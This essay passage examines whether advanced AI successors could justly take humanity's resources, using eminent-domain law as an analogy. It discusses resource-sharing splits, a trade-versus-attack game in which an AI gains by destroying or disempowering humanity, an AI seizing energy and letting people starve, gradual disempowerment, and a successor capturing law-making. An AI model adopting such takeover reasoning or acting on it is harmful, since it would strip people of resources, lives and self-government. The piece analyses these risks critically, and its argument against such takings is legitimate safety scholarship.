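| Share for humans | Share for super-beneficiaries | How it rates |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | best from an ordinary human perspective |
| 0% | 100% | best from a total utilitarian perspective |
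| 0.01% | 99.99% | about 99.99% as good as the utilitarian's favorite, and perhaps 90% or more as good as the human favorite |

The high human rating depends on the expectation that digital minds will make the world many orders of magnitude richer than it is now. If total wealth grew 10,000-fold, 0.01 percent of it would equal everything humans have today. If it grew a million-fold, that share would be worth 100 times as much. As a rough check, 0.01 percent of the Sun's output is more than 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

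I think this is a good answer to anyone who says humans must keep everything. It is a poor argument for forcing a transfer, since an offer that generous would persuade most owners to sell. It also makes a transfer without payment very hard to defend, because the successors could make humanity rich for a ten-thousandth of what they have.

The 90 percent rating is Shulman and Bostrom's judgment about an ordinary human perspective, and individuals would differ. If people worldwide refused to leave home at any price as often as in Nadler and Diamond's first experiment, money could not compensate about 750 million of the world's eight billion people. A division of resources would therefore have to leave people particular places as well as a percentage of the total. Humans could keep the Earth and still let the successors have nearly everything else.

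Fair market value also assumes that the owner can buy a replacement. The owner of a condemned house can use the award to buy another because the city has not taken every house. If successors took all the farmland and energy, no amount of money could buy replacements. At least part of the compensation would have to be things people need to live.

When an owner dies, a court can ordinarily pay the compensation to the heirs. If humanity died out, its only possible heirs would be the successors taking its resources, so they would be paying themselves.

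### Holding the new owner to the deal

If the successors promised humans their 0.01 percent and broke the promise, humans would have even less recourse than Detroit had when General Motors fell short of its jobs forecast. Salib and Goldstein conclude that a contract in which an AI and a company promise not to harm each other would be worthless. If the AI broke it by destroying or permanently disempowering humanity, there would be no court left to hear the case and perhaps no one left to bring it.

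They would rely on trade instead. In their model, a side that attacks while the other is peaceful gains 5,000 and the game ends, while each honest exchange brings both sides 3. After 1,667 exchanges, trading has paid better than attacking would have. They leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less, and suggest that it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. But if each exchange counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, the total can never exceed 3,000, and attacking always pays better. The numbers are only illustrative, and bigger gains from trade would make trading pay better again, but the argument depends heavily on the AI being patient.

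Salib and Goldstein also explain when this protection would end. Once resources have moved to whoever uses them best, AI systems would have a reason to keep trading only if human labor were still worth something to them. Human labor could still have value even if AI systems were better at every task. An AI short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers and save the chips for work it valued more. But if it were short of energy, which humans also need, it would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

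Hanson is more optimistic about people who have nothing to sell. He compares them to retirees choosing a country to live in, who mostly need their neighbors to respect property. If the law that keeps the peace among robots also protects humans, he expects human savings to buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich universe. Guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, adds that an AI with wages and assets has something to lose from a revolution, because a revolution would threaten the framework in which the AI acquired them.

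How much this helps depends on whether the successors could rob humans without making one another fear for their own property. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson, begins with the problem that a powerful creature would seem to gain by taking a person's property whenever its value to the creature, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds that of anything the person could produce with it. The writer thought Hanson had not explained much, but later came to think somewhat better of his view. Retirees are safe partly because today's workers expect to retire. No AI expects to become human, so AIs could easily distinguish a rule that only humans may lose their property from a threat to everyone's property.

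Salib and Goldstein give a historical example that supports both sides. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and confiscated their assets. Foreign lenders could not recover loans to merchants it had imprisoned, and became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchants. The damage spread beyond the victims, as Hanson's argument would predict, but the Inquisition continued despite it.

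Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that describing a good division is easier than preventing one side from later overriding the other's interests. They briefly suggest only one way to prevent this, which is to create a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement. This requires deciding whether it is acceptable to design someone's preferences so that they will agree with you. Shulman and Bostrom think this may be easier to justify for a digital mind than for a child, since a programmer has to give a digital mind *some* preferences. Even so, humans would depend on digital minds they could not replace to protect them.

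To enforce a bargain, humans would therefore have to keep control of something the successors needed, as a county keeps ownership of land it leases to a factory. They would also have to transfer the rest in stages, as the successors kept their promises.

### Losing a little at a time

Transferring resources in stages carries its own risk. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose control without any AI system planning to seize it. Labor receives about 60 percent of US national income, and what people buy with their wages shapes what the economy produces. If AI systems replace human workers, people lose that income and the influence it gives them. If AI systems can also use land and energy more efficiently than people do, markets will shift those resources away from human uses, and people may struggle to afford necessities even as the economy booms.

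Governments might not help, since they listen to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to listen less once AI systems fill those roles, and compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI systems, uses the same comparison to argue that legislatures must pass the tax before they lose the incentive to. But *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses corporations run by AI systems, points out that humans can tax and redistribute those corporations' wealth and will still have the vote. Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that redistribution makes people depend on the state at the time when it stops needing them.

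Takings law would apply to almost none of this. A voluntary sale is not a taking, and a tax normally isn't either. As with the county that adopts ten small rules, a judge who looks at each step separately may never find one that goes too far. Suppose humans sell 1 percent of their remaining land and energy supplies every year, always at a fair price. They would have 37 percent of what they started with after a century and less than 1 percent after five centuries, without anyone ever having a takings claim.

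That outcome is not necessarily bad. A shrinking share of a much larger total can make people richer, as the 0.01 percent example shows, and they may have been right to sell. Hanson concedes in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that other people's wealthier descendants may outbid yours for scarce things such as sea views, but he thinks modest savings and secure property rights would let many descendants survive. Losing the ability to change course is more worrying. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilization's direction and cannot realistically restore it. Reviewers of gradual transfers could use a similar standard, checking at intervals whether people still control enough resources to refuse the next transfer and undo the last.

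The forecast may be wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticizes these scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Rules of thumb, title and life

A utilitarian might say that all these conditions are only proxies for welfare. Cities exaggerate the benefits of their projects and underestimate what owners lose, so it makes sense to require a public use and compensation. On this argument, if we *know* that the new holder will make better use of the resources, we no longer need the conditions.

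This is a fair account of part of the law. Much of what went wrong in Poletown and New London was bad forecasting, and assuming that the successors would do better removes that problem from the argument. In practice, somebody would have to judge whether they would, and the most likely judges are the successors and the companies that build them, which both have a stake in the answer. They would also have to compare the strength of different beings' preferences, which Shulman and Bostrom show requires contestable assumptions. A utilitarian should care about the risk of misjudgment too, because leaving humans 0.01 percent of the resources gives up only a ten-thousandth of the possible value. Anyone who sees even a one-in-a-thousand chance that eliminating humanity would be as bad as losing all of that value should accept that loss.

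Others may doubt that humanity has any title to its resources. Nobody gave people the Earth, other animals lived on it first, and much present ownership began with conquest. Strictly speaking, humanity doesn't own anything, because property belongs to individuals, companies and states. These facts weaken the claim that humans deserve everything within reach, but they don't give the successors a title. Nor would the successors' skill at using the resources, since that has never been enough to make someone an owner.

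Late in Adams's novel, Dent learns that mice had ordered and paid for the Earth, so humans had only ever lived on someone else's property. That does not make the demolition easier to excuse, because the worst thing the Vogons did was kill the people who lived there.

The most serious weakness of the analogy to eminent domain is that it favors the taker too much. Eminent domain applies only to property. An American city can condemn a house if it pays market value, but it cannot condemn the owner's life or right to vote at any price. Taking all the food and energy that people depend on would kill them, and meeting the public use and compensation requirements would not justify that.

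Self-government is also not property, so takings law does not protect it. A successor could buy property only from willing sellers, pay them generously and leave the rest in human ownership, while taking over the power to make the laws that secure that ownership. No owner would have a takings claim, but humans would keep their remaining property only as long as the successor allowed.
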